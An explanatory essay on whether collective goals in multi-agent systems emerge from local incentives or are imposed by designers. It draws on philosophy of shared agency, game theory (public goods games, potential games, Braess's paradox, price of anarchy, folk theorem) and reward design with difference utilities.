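# Can collective goals emerge from the bottom up in multi-agent systems, or must they be imposed?

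## What a collective goal is, and what it means for one to emerge

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Complexity science uses "agent" broadly to mean anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of its own goal or value. An agent does not have to think, and *Complexity and Philosophy* counts people, ants, cells and even molecules as agents. Traders in a market, robots in a warehouse and language models that divide up a programming job all form multi-agent systems.

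Groups of agents often behave as though they were pursuing a goal. A termite colony builds a mound, for example, and a team of robots spreads out over a search area. Sometimes this is because somebody gave the members the objective. In other cases nobody did, and the goal, if it is one, emerged from members acting for their own reasons. Researchers in economics, biology, philosophy and computer science disagree about how often that happens, partly because they mean different things by a collective goal.

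### A public goods game

The public goods game, a standard experiment in economics, shows how one agent's interest and the group's can part. Four players hold 10 tokens each, and each secretly decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, contributors or not. A player's payoff, the number that measures how well that player did, is whatever the player kept plus a quarter of the enlarged pot:

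payoff = 10 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all contributions)

A token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 to each player, including the one who gave it. The giver loses 0.6, and the group's total rises by 0.6. If players either keep everything or contribute everything, five outcomes are possible.

| Players who contribute | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each keeper | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
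| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

An agent's private optimum is the outcome that is best by its own measure. In this game, each player's private optimum is keeping everything while the other three contribute, which gives that player 22 and the others 12 each. No two players can reach their private optima at once. The system optimum is the outcome that is best by the measure applied to the whole group. If that measure is the sum of payoffs, the system optimum is full contribution, which gives each player 16.

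Full contribution is not stable, since any player can raise its payoff from 16 to 22 by keeping instead of contributing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own. The only one in this game is for everyone to keep, which leaves each player with 10. Economists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off if all make it. In *Collective intelligence as a public good*, Leonard and Levin (2022) describe the same problem in bird flocks, fish schools and robot teams. They write that the only equilibria within reach may yield less than the social optimum, although a second-best outcome can still be better than what individuals would manage alone.

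The system optimum depends on how the group is scored, which the players do not choose and their conduct does not settle. Full contribution is still optimal if the group is scored by its worst-off member, but if it is scored by its best-off member, the optimum is the outcome with one free rider.

### Three senses of "collective goal"

In the weakest sense, a collective goal is a set of coinciding aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry gives an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered about a park all run to the one shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. The group wants to reach the shelter only in the sense that each person separately wants to, and if half of them were absent, the rest would still run.

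A group may also have an as-if goal, a state that it reliably moves towards as though it were seeking it, whether or not any member has that state in view. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is to ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of termites. Supposing that a colony wants to build a mound can predict its behaviour very well, although supposing the same of a single termite reveals little about it. The report also gives a hypothetical example from computing, in which moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to raise engagement or to filter unwanted posts, might together push users' political views in one direction.

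The most demanding sense is a jointly held goal, an objective that members represent and hold as the group's. In Searle's example, the people in the park make exactly the same movements, this time as dancers performing a piece, and each runs as part of something that "we" are doing. Philosophers disagree about what makes an intention shared in this way. Michael Bratman explains it in terms of ordinary individual intentions: each of us intends that we paint the house, and intends that our plans for painting it fit together. If one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share the intention. Margaret Gilbert holds that each party must openly express readiness for a joint commitment, which nobody may then leave without the others' agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* entry, it seems that we can attribute such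 an intention only to the participants together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of a person's intentions are that person's own.

People can have the same aim, and know that they do, without holding it as a joint goal. Searle argues against simpler accounts with the example of a graduating class at a business school. Every graduate believes in Adam Smith's invisible hand and intends to help humanity by pursuing selfish interests. The graduates share an end and have the beliefs about one another that those accounts require, but it is implausible to say that they are acting together. Conversely, a large organisation can have a goal at the top that its members do not hold. In an example from the entry on shared agency, the United States funds physics to win the space race. A graduate student takes the money, does the research and teaches the engineers, but does not care about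 the Soviet Union.

A test for as-if goals must be stricter than whether assuming the goal helps predict behaviour, because almost anything passes that test. Even a stone can be described as maximising a utility that is the same whatever happens. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring that an agent change how it chooses when the mechanisms around it change. For groups, the paper compares a detailed causal model, which contains every member with its own incentives, with a coarse one that replaces the group with a single agent. The coarse model is valid if an intervention on the detailed model, once translated, has the same effect in the coarse one.

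The paper's simplest case is a learning program made of two parts. An "actor" picks actions, and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate that prediction is, so neither part maximises the reward itself. The paper proves that a single agent that does maximise the reward is a valid coarse model of the pair. Engineers build actors and critics to get this result, so the pair's as-if goal was imposed, and we can't tell where a group's goal came from just by knowing in which sense the group has it.

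A group can also pass this test to a greater or lesser degree. Jørgensen and his co-authors simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their average error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that assumed no change. Under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it was 0.062 against 1.254. When a randomly drawn citizen decided, the single-agent model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645. This last result is weaker evidence than the other two, because the error may partly reflect the difficulty of fitting the model to a random rule.

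One of their proofs shows that a group is not an agent in the stricter sense if no member's way of acting responds to changes in the mechanisms around it. The proof assumes that every change in the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the coarse model preserves everything the group's decision depends on. Under these assumptions, a termite colony whose members follow fixed building rules would not be an agent in this sense, however well we could predict the colony's behavior from its mound.

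### Emergence without a jointly held goal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that a complex whole exhibits but none of its parts exhibits on its own. Behaviour that is merely the sum of what the parts do does not count. The report also separates emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A colony's ability to build a mound is a capability, while the mound it builds towards is a goal. An emergent goal is a collective goal that the agents' interaction produces and that nobody specified beforehand. An imposed goal comes from outside the interaction, from a designer, a ruler or the author of a model. Much that emerges in groups is not a goal at all, or is one only in the sense that the group acts as if it had that goal.

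In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, coloured agents stand for households. According to the supplement to *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (2020), an agent moves to a new random place when too few of its neighbours share its colour. A pattern of single-colour districts forms, although the agents' rule concerns only their own neighbours and no agent has a representation of the map.

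*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes research in which populations of language models, without central direction, settled on social conventions that every member adopted. An agent that gains by matching whomever it meets has enough reason to choose the more common option, whether or not it wants the whole population to agree. The populations also developed strong collective biases, so the order that emerged was not entirely harmless.

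*Cooperation.* Suppose the four players repeat the public goods game, and each contributes everything until somebody keeps any tokens, then keeps everything in all later rounds. The first player to keep everything gets 22 instead of 16 in that round, but 10 instead of 16 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, the gain of 6 does not outweigh the expected losses, and full contribution becomes a Nash equilibrium. The group then reaches its system optimum of 64 a round, although each player cares only about their own tokens. Universal keeping is still an equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

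Reliable joint effects can also be side effects. Many people pursuing their own projects may together cause severe pollution that none of them intends, and philosophers disagree about whether they do this jointly. If a filter removed the pollution, nobody would work to restore it. One can informally check any supposed as-if goal in the same way, by seeing whether the group makes up for an obstacle or just stops producing the result.

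### Local interaction or a specified objective

Those who think local interaction is enough for collective goals to emerge start from agents that "only care about their own goal or fitness" (*Complexity and Philosophy*) and at first ignore everyone else. Their interactions then produce system-wide effects that no agent expected and that nobody could have inferred from the local rules. The best evidence for this view comes from ant and termite colonies, which coordinate on a large scale without an engineer's plan. Its supporters also argue that nobody knows enough to direct every member of a large system, so any order it has must come largely from below.

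The opposing view, common among people who have to make systems work, is that somebody must organise the agents around the system's goals. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can be intelligent and achieve its own goals safely, yet still be unable to cooperate with others on the goals of the system. Even if every agent is safe by its own requirements, a widely distributed system may deadlock, with each agent waiting for another, or fall into livelock, where all keep acting and nothing advances. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, the computer scientist Jochen Fromm describes a more general conflict between engineering, which means "imposed purpose and function", and the autonomy of agents. The more freedom an agent has to act independently, the less anyone can guarantee its function in the larger system, and the agent may even begin to destroy that system.

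To some extent these camps are answering different questions. Order can arise without a designer, as it does among termites, but deadlocks show that one cannot count on it. The public goods game is a problem for the first camp, because an outcome where everyone keeps what they have is as much a product of local interaction as a flock or a mound. If every goal needs someone to specify it, as the second camp holds, then the specifier's goal needs explaining too, and sometimes the specifier is itself a group that settled the matter by a vote.

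Engineers have turned the dispute into two design methods. *Top-down vs bottom-up methodologies in multi-agent system design* (Crespi, Galstyan and Lerman, 2008) compares them on a load-balancing problem in robotics. A top-down designer specifies the state of the whole system, assuming at first that every component knows everything, and then decentralises the solution by replacing that global knowledge with communication. A bottom-up designer starts from the requirements and capabilities of individual components and lets the global behaviour emerge from their interactions with each other and with their environment. Under certain assumptions about communication and the external environment, the two methods gave very similar solutions.

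That finding is less surprising given that designers can impose a goal on a system that works from the bottom up. Leonard and Levin describe robots that must spread out to monitor a region. The designers choose a measure of coverage that improves as the distances between the robots and the places they watch get shorter. They then program each robot to move to the centre of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot. A robot needs only the relative positions of its nearest neighbours to follow this rule, and the team arrives at the best coverage with nobody in command. Control is entirely local, but the goal is still imposed, because the designers chose the measure first and then looked for a rule that would serve it.

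In a similar case from the same paper, robots each take noisy measurements of part of a signal. A central computer with all the data could estimate the whole signal more accurately than any robot alone. The robots can match that accuracy if each shares information with a few others, the network connects every pair by some path, and the updates are frequent enough. Here too, "decentralised" describes how the group does the job, without specifying who set it.

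Fromm thinks neither top-down planning nor bottom-up search works alone. Planning fails because the global behaviour that local rules produce is unpredictable. In a bottom-up search, the number of possible systems grows exponentially with the number of states, elements and rules, and only the requirements for the whole can narrow the search. Fromm recommends the scientific method, which here means stating a hypothesis about which rules will produce which behaviour, running the simulation, and revising. This is sensible advice for builders, but someone must still have requirements to judge the runs against.

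### What the author of a model supplies

Most of the evidence on emergent goals comes from models, and a modeller can build the goal in at several points, some easier to notice than others. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), who wrote the ODD protocol as a standard format for describing simulations, say the most important design decision is which key processes the modeller imposes through parameters and rules and which arise from the agents' own adaptive decisions. Their supplement treats the difference as a matter of degree. Emergent results vary in complex and perhaps unpredictable ways when the agents or their environment change, while imposed results are relatively predictable and independent of what the agents do.

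For collective goals, four questions cover the ground. Did the author supply the target, the payoffs, the agents' dispositions, or the measure of success?

| What the author may supply | What it fixes | In the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The state that the agents are to reach | None |
| Payoffs | How each agent's result depends on everyone's choices | The factor of 1.6 and the equal split |
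| Dispositions | How agents choose, learn and respond to one another | Each player maximises its own payoff |
| Measure of success | The standard by which the author scores the group | The sum of the four payoffs |

Each of the first three can bring about full contribution. An author can instruct the players to contribute. Raising the factor from 1.6 to 5 changes the payoffs so that each token in the pot returns 1.25 to its giver, which removes the dilemma. Players who value the others' tokens as much as their own will contribute even at the original factor, because each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total. People in laboratories contribute more than pure self-interest predicts, which is a good reason to list dispositions separately from payoffs.

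Changing the measure of success changes how we judge the players' behaviour, not how they behave. A rising score on the author's measure is therefore weak evidence that the group has a goal of its own, unless the group also maintains the same state when circumstances change.

Modellers can supply a collective goal in ways that are easy to miss. The ODD supplement notes that they can give agents objectives that serve the larger system the agents belong to, as with members of a team, social insects or cells in a tissue. Each agent in such a model has the collective goal built in from the start. Where agents evolve their behaviour during the simulation, the supplement advises modellers to report what problem the agents had to solve while they evolved, since that problem can set a target even when the finished agents contain no explicit one.

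In a partial model, the author supplies the target, either openly or through the payoffs or dispositions, and the agents produce only the movement towards it. Such a model explains how agents come to serve a collective goal, which can be a real achievement, particularly when their private optima conflict with it, but it does not explain where the goal comes from. This distinction matters most when an author describes the result as emergent. For example, *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) reports that alignment between individual and collective "emerges endogenously", but its model fixes the shared target beforehand and uses a parameter to set how far the agents give up their private targets.

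## When private incentives alone lead to the system optimum

Agents that care only about their own results sometimes bring a group to its system optimum without a shared target or a leader. Suppose, for example, that 4,000 drivers travel from A to B every morning, through either C or D. On the route through C, the first road takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and the second always takes 45 minutes. The route through D has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. Nowé (2012), in *Selfish routing*, works out what the drivers will do. If 3,000 go through C, their trip takes 75 minutes and everyone else's takes 55, so some of them have a reason to switch. Once 2,000 drivers use each route, every trip takes 65 minutes, and a driver who switched would need 65.01.

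The even split is also the system optimum if the measure is total travel time. With 3,000 drivers on one route and 1,000 on the other, the total is 20,000 minutes higher, and with all 4,000 on one route it is 80,000 minutes higher. The drivers reach the lowest total although none of them cares about it.

### A function that every selfish move improves

In some games, this kind of self-interested adjustment is certain to settle down. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential game as one in which a single function, the potential, tracks every player's incentive to change its choice. Let a stand for the choices of all players, and a′ for the same choices except that player i has changed its own. If uᵢ is player i's payoff, a function P is a potential when, for every player and every such change,

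uᵢ(a′) − uᵢ(a) = P(a′) − P(a)

The proof that selfish players climb P takes two steps:

1. A player who changes its choice to its own advantage raises its payoff, and so raises P by the same amount.
2. If the number of outcomes is finite, P cannot rise for ever, so the changes must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

Players therefore move as though P were their common objective, even if none of them knows of it. Drivers want to reduce their travel time, so their moves lower the potential instead of raising it. Each road contributes to the potential the sum of the travel times it would have with one driver, with two, and so on up to the number now using it. A driver who leaves a road removes the last term of its sum, which is the time that driver was spending there. Joining another road adds a term equal to the time the driver will now spend on it. The potential thus changes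 by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit a version of this result for continuous traffic to work by Martin Beckmann and colleagues in the 1950s.

Lowering the potential is an as-if goal by the previous section's informal test, because the group corrects for disturbances. If an accident pushes 3,000 drivers onto one route, they drift back towards an even split once the road is clear. The modeller supplied the travel times and the drivers' preference for short trips, and the drivers' choices produced the split.

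The argument assumes that agents adjust one at a time, or at least gradually. If all 4,000 drivers start on the route through C and react to the delay on the same morning, they will all go through D the next day and return to C the day after. Nowé thinks it more likely that some people switch more readily than others, in which case traffic settles close to the equilibrium.

A potential also requires the agents to affect one another symmetrically. In traffic, this means roughly that each driver must delay the others as much as they delay that driver. Dietrich Braess described this condition in a 1968 German paper, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. The condition fails when cars and lorries share a road, and the equilibrium then no longer solves a single minimisation problem.

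Some games have no potential. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The loser can always gain by turning their coin over, so the players can cycle through the same four outcomes forever. A potential would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

Even when the potential matches the group's welfare, the group can get stuck in a suboptimal outcome. Two colleagues might each earn 2 if both use a new filing system, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. Their shared payoff is the potential, so every selfish move helps them both. But if both now use the old system, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay with it unless something else, such as the learned habits described in a later section, moves them both.

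### When the potential and the total disagree

A potential does not have to measure how well the group is doing. In the public goods game, the potential falls by 0.6 with every token contributed, even though the group's total payoff rises, so selfish moves lead steadily away from the system optimum.

The economist Arthur Pigou described a milder conflict in 1920, using an example with two roads. In the usual modern version, many drivers choose between a wide road and a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it is faster unless everyone takes it, in which case it also takes an hour. All the drivers end up on the narrow road, and the average trip takes an hour.

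The average trip time when a share x takes the narrow road is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still need an hour, and the other half now need only 30 minutes. No one is worse off than at the equilibrium, where the average is 4/3 times as high. But the arrangement cannot last, because anyone on the wide road can save almost half an hour by switching to the other road.

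For so many drivers, the potential is 1 − x + x²/2. It falls until x reaches 1, so selfish drivers keep moving to the narrow road until they are all on it. Compared with total travel time, the potential omits half of x², which is the delay that drivers cause one another. A driver who joins the narrow road spends x hours there and adds another x hours to everyone else's trips combined, but considers only their own x hours when choosing. Roughgarden and Tardos show that selfish drivers would reach the optimum if the time they acted on included the delay they cause. Road tolls are based on the same reasoning. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe the same fault in computer networks where each router sends data along the path that is quickest for its own traffic.

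Sometimes the omission does no harm. If every road's travel time is strictly proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, total travel time is exactly twice the potential, so the same pattern of traffic minimises both. The 4,000 drivers do have fixed 45-minute roads, but each route contains one, so the fixed time is the same on either route. Selfish routing therefore works for them because of the layout of the roads, and a small change to that layout is enough to undo it.

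### Braess's paradox

Suppose the authorities open a link from C to D that takes no time. A driver who has reached C can now continue to D and take the congestible road to B. The first driver to try this arrives in 40.01 minutes instead of 65. Each congestible road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute alternative. The new route is therefore best for every driver, whatever the others do. When all of them take it, the trip lasts 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

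The potential and the total move in opposite directions between the old equilibrium and the new one:

| Traffic pattern | Potential, in minutes | Total travel time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drivers on each old route, link empty | 220,020 | 260,000 |
| 1,750 drivers on each old route, 500 on the link | 208,148 | 258,750 |
| All 4,000 drivers on the link | 160,040 | 320,000 |

The middle pattern has the lowest total travel time, so the link is of some use. But Nowé points out that the average saving is only 19 seconds, with 500 drivers now needing 45 minutes and the other 3,500 needing 67.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure. Braess judged a traffic pattern by its longest trip, and by that standard it is best to leave the new link empty. He saw no mathematical reason to prefer either the longest trip or the average, and left the choice to traffic planners. By either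 measure, 80 minutes for everyone is worse than 65.

In Braess's example, whether the extra road does harm depends on the amount of traffic. With six units of traffic, the road raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92. With two units, it lowers travel time from 61 to 52, because the roads are nearly empty and the shortcut is quicker. With 20 units, nobody uses the new road. The shape of the network matters too. For networks with one origin and one destination, Milchtaich proved that the paradox can occur if and only if the network is not series-parallel, meaning it cannot be built just by joining roads end to end and side by side. Pigou's two-road network is series-parallel, so raising a road's travel time cannot help all the drivers there, although their equilibrium is still inefficient.

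Traffic has improved in several cities after a road was closed or removed. Congestion eased when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990, and traffic in Seoul sped up after the city demolished an expressway. These cases are consistent with Braess's account but don't confirm it, because some people stop making trips when a road disappears, and fewer cars would also shorten delays.

### The price of anarchy

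The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses through uncoordinated self-interest. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines it as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. For costs, this is the highest cost at any equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is a system optimum. The value is 4/3 for Pigou's roads and 320,000/258,750, or about 1.24, for the 4,000 drivers with the link.

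Agents with no real conflict can also do badly on this measure. Suppose two computers each toss a coin to choose between two identical connections. Neither can improve its odds by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they pick the same connection, which then carries both loads, so the expected load on the busier connection is 1.5, compared with 1 if they had agreed to separate. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that when the score is the load on the busier connection, 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two identical connections and any number of agents. One computer on each connection is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also define a price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum and equals 1 here.

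If every road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic x, ax + b with a and b not negative, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however large the network. Roughgarden and Tardos prove this by comparing full traffic with half of it. Let T be the total travel time at equilibrium, and remove half the drivers from every route. On a road with traffic x, one more driver adds about 2ax + b to the total, so at half traffic that driver adds about ax + b, the road's travel time at the original equilibrium. Since all the routes used at equilibrium took equally long, and no other route was faster, the halved pattern is the best way to route half the drivers. Its total travel time is at least T/4. Whatever routes the missing drivers take when they return, they add at least their old equilibrium travel time, a total of T/2. Every way of routing all the drivers therefore has a total travel time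 of at least 3T/4.

Pigou's two roads already reach this bound, so complicated networks with linear delays are no worse in this respect than the simplest one. Steeper delays can exceed it. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, everyone still takes it and needs an hour. Sending 21 per cent of the drivers by the wide road would cut the narrow road's time to about five and a half minutes and the average to 17 minutes. As the power grows, the optimal average time approaches zero while the equilibrium stays at one hour, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

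This is a serious qualification, since real delays often rise sharply as a road or connection fills up. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that even when delays are steep, the total delay at equilibrium is never more than that of the best routing of twice as much traffic. An engineer who can't direct traffic may therefore be able to compensate by adding capacity, provided the addition doesn't cause Braess's paradox.

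### Repetition and reciprocity

Commuters face the same choice every morning, so they can enforce an agreement in a way they could not on a single trip. Suppose they agree to stay off the link, and to use it every day from then on if anyone breaks the agreement. This is a harsh form of reciprocity, the practice of treating others as they have treated you. Under the agreement, each driver's commute takes 65 minutes. The first driver to break it gets to work in 40.01 minutes that day, but takes 80 minutes every day afterwards.

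Whether the agreement holds depends on how much drivers care about later days. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that an agent gives to the next round's result relative to this round's. A δ of 0.9 means that a minute tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a minute today, and a minute the day after as 0.81. It can equally stand for the chance that there will be another round. Over an endless series of mornings, keeping the agreement costs 65/(1 − δ), and breaking it costs 40.01 + 80δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

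δ ≥ (65 − 40.01) / (80 − 40.01) ≈ 0.625

At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement takes 650 minutes and breaking it takes 760. At δ = 0.5, keeping it takes 130 minutes and breaking it takes 120, so cheating is quicker. In general, the agreement holds only if δ is at least the one-off gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheat's result that day and on each day of punishment. For the public goods game this gives 6/12, the threshold of one half found earlier.

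The threat is credible because no driver gains by staying off the link once everyone else is using it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than some equilibrium of the single round. The players do this by returning to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates.

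With 4,000 drivers, the main difficulty is probably detecting and punishing cheats rather than patience. A single cheat adds 0.6 seconds to the trip of each driver on the road from D to B, which nobody would notice, and the agreed punishment would add 15 minutes a day to everyone's travel for one person's offence. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasises that the scope for cooperation in large populations depends on who interacts with whom, what information agents have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Reciprocity is easier to imagine between two firms that see each other's prices every week than among drivers in a city's rush hour.

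Private incentives can also fail to sustain cooperation when players know when the game will end. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a social dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people often cooperate anyway when the number of rounds is large. One explanation is that players have reason to protect their reputations if their partner might cooperate irrationally or retaliate even at a loss.

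When the game has no end date, the difficulty is that repetition allows too many equilibria. Suppose two players of the dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Mutual cooperation in every round is an equilibrium if δ is at least one half. Suppose instead that Anna always cooperates and Ben defects in every second round, so that Anna averages 1.5 a round and Ben averages 4. If any departure from this pattern leads both to defect from then on, Anna would get only 1 a round after deviating, so she keeps cooperating if she is patient enough. This pattern is also an equilibrium, as is defection in every round.

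The folk theorem generalises this example. Each player can secure a minimum payoff however the others behave, which is 1 in this case. If the players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimum can arise at a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Fair and efficient outcomes meet this condition, but so do many that are neither. The theorem does not cover how a group would arrive at one equilibrium instead of another, and in the repeated dilemma the system optimum is only one of many possible equilibrium outcomes.

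Laboratory experiments support this limit. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and tracked their choices as they gained experience. Cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always grow where it could. In the published version, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation must be a possible equilibrium action to arise with experience. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), also finds cooperation more likely when players can support it in equilibrium. Incentives therefore affect how likely cooperation is, but they do not determine whether a particular group will achieve it.

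### Where the payoffs come from

The 4,000 drivers are equally selfish before and after the link opens. In both cases their choices lower a potential that none of them intends to lower, so the group acts as if it had an objective, which emerged from private incentives. Minimizing that potential also minimizes total travel time only when the link is closed. Closing it would bring every trip back to 65 minutes, even if the drivers stayed just as selfish.

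Private incentives can therefore lead a group to its system optimum on their own, but only when the payoffs already favor it. In traffic, the payoffs depend partly on physics and partly on the road builders, who may not have had the system optimum in mind. In other cases, someone chooses the payoffs for a purpose. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes the common structure of two research traditions that study this kind of design. In both, a principal sets the rules, agents with their own goals choose their strategies, and the result is judged by a criterion that the principal or the theorist supplies. The collective goal is the principal's, even though the agents find the equilibrium themselves.

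## Writing the system's goal into the agents' rewards

When agents' private payoffs do not favour the system optimum, a designer who controls those payoffs can change them. This is useful because agents with their own goals can defeat the system's purpose. Wolpert and Tumer consider central control of every choice brittle and hard to scale. They instead propose giving each agent a learning program and a reward chosen so that an agent that gets better at earning its own reward also serves the whole system. They call the design of such systems collective intelligence. The designer needs agents that are fairly good at learning, but not a detailed model of the system.

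### World utility and private utilities

The design starts from a world utility, G, which scores the behaviour of the whole system. In a data network, G might be the total cost of delivering all the traffic, which the designer wants to keep low. Each agent then receives a private utility, which it learns to improve. The designer does not need to know which traffic pattern scores best, because the agents are meant to find it.

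Private utilities have to be aligned with G, the system's utility. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if a change in one agent's action raises that agent's private utility exactly when it raises G. Private utilities can add up to G without being aligned with it. In the public goods game, the four payoffs add up to the group's total, but each player still gains by keeping its tokens, which lowers that total.

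The simplest factored design rewards every agent with G itself, but agents in a large group find it hard to learn from this reward. Suppose the four players are learning programs and each receives the group's total as its reward. A player that contributes all 10 tokens raises that reward by 6, while the other three can change it by as much as 18 in the same round. If there were 99 other players and each token were still worth as much to the group, the others could change the reward by as much as 594, and the player would have difficulty detecting any effect of its own choice.

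Wolpert and Tumer therefore also want private utilities to have high learnability, which means that an agent's utility responds strongly to its own actions compared with everyone else's. A player's original payoff is more learnable than the group's total, since the others can change it by only 12, but a player rewarded with it learns to keep its tokens. Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the two requirements usually conflict because a utility that reflects whether an agent is working against the others has to depend on what the others do, which makes it complicated and hard to optimise.

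### The difference utility

Their solution is to subtract from G the value that G would have had without the agent's action. Let a stand for the actions of all agents, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ for a fixed action that replaces i's own. The difference utility of agent i is

dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

If cᵢ means doing nothing, the formula measures what the agent adds by taking part. Wolpert and Tumer named this the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film, whose hero sees the world as it would be if he had never been born.

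The proof that difference utilities are aligned with G is short:

1. Agent i changes its action, and nobody else does.
2. The subtracted term does not contain i's action, so it stays the same.
3. Therefore dᵢ(a′) − dᵢ(a) = G(a′) − G(a).

This is the condition for a potential game, with the group's score G as the potential. The designer has set the rewards so that when one agent changes its action to raise its own reward, G rises too.

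In the public goods game, G is 40 + 0.6 × (sum of all contributions). Replacing player i's contribution with zero gives 40 + 0.6 × (sum of the others' contributions), so the difference is 0.6 × (player i's contribution). Contributing 10 tokens lowers a player's own payoff by 6 but raises its difference utility by 6. The other players' choices cancel out completely here because every token adds the same amount to the total. Some noise remains when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do.

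The replacement can also be the agent's average action. For a player who contributes everything half the time and nothing the other half, the reward is then 3 for contributing and −3 for keeping, so the gap is still 6. Tumer and Wolpert tested this version on groups of up to 1,000 faulty measuring devices. Each agent decided whether its device would join the set whose readings were averaged, and G was the error of that average. Agents rewarded with G learned poorly. Agents whose replacement was their average action did best, and in the largest group their result was about 20 times better than a simple search's. A fixed replacement action helped less, so the choice of replacement affects how well agents learn even though it does not affect alignment.

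Even aligned agents can get stuck when only a joint change would help. If lifting a table takes two robots and neither is lifting, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a difference utility of zero and no reason to start. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a remedy called D++, which adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the score changes.

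### Tolls and routers

Road tolls can work in the same way. When a share x of drivers uses Pigou's narrow road, each driver's difference utility is a loss of 2x hours, made up of x hours of their own travel time and x hours of delay to others. A toll worth x hours makes drivers count that delay too. They then compare 2x hours with the one hour that the wide road takes, and settle at x = 1/2, the system optimum.

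A driver on the narrow road now spends 30 minutes travelling and pays the equivalent of another 30, so no driver is better off than before unless the authority returns the money. If it divides the money equally among all drivers, each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes, and everyone's net cost falls from 60 minutes to 45.

Wolpert and Tumer regard tolls as a special case of replacing agents' goals. A toll is added to what a driver already wants, whereas the designer of a router can discard its original goal. They tried this in simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers. One set of routers knew the current load on every part of the network and always sent data by the lowest-cost path. The others learned from a difference reward, which was the total cost minus what it would have been without any traffic to the same destination. This was only a rough estimate of what a router's decision affected.

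The table shows the average cost per data packet in a six-sided network before and after adding a link that can cause Braess's paradox.

| Load | Cheapest path, no link | Cheapest path, with link | Learning routers, no link | Learning routers, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

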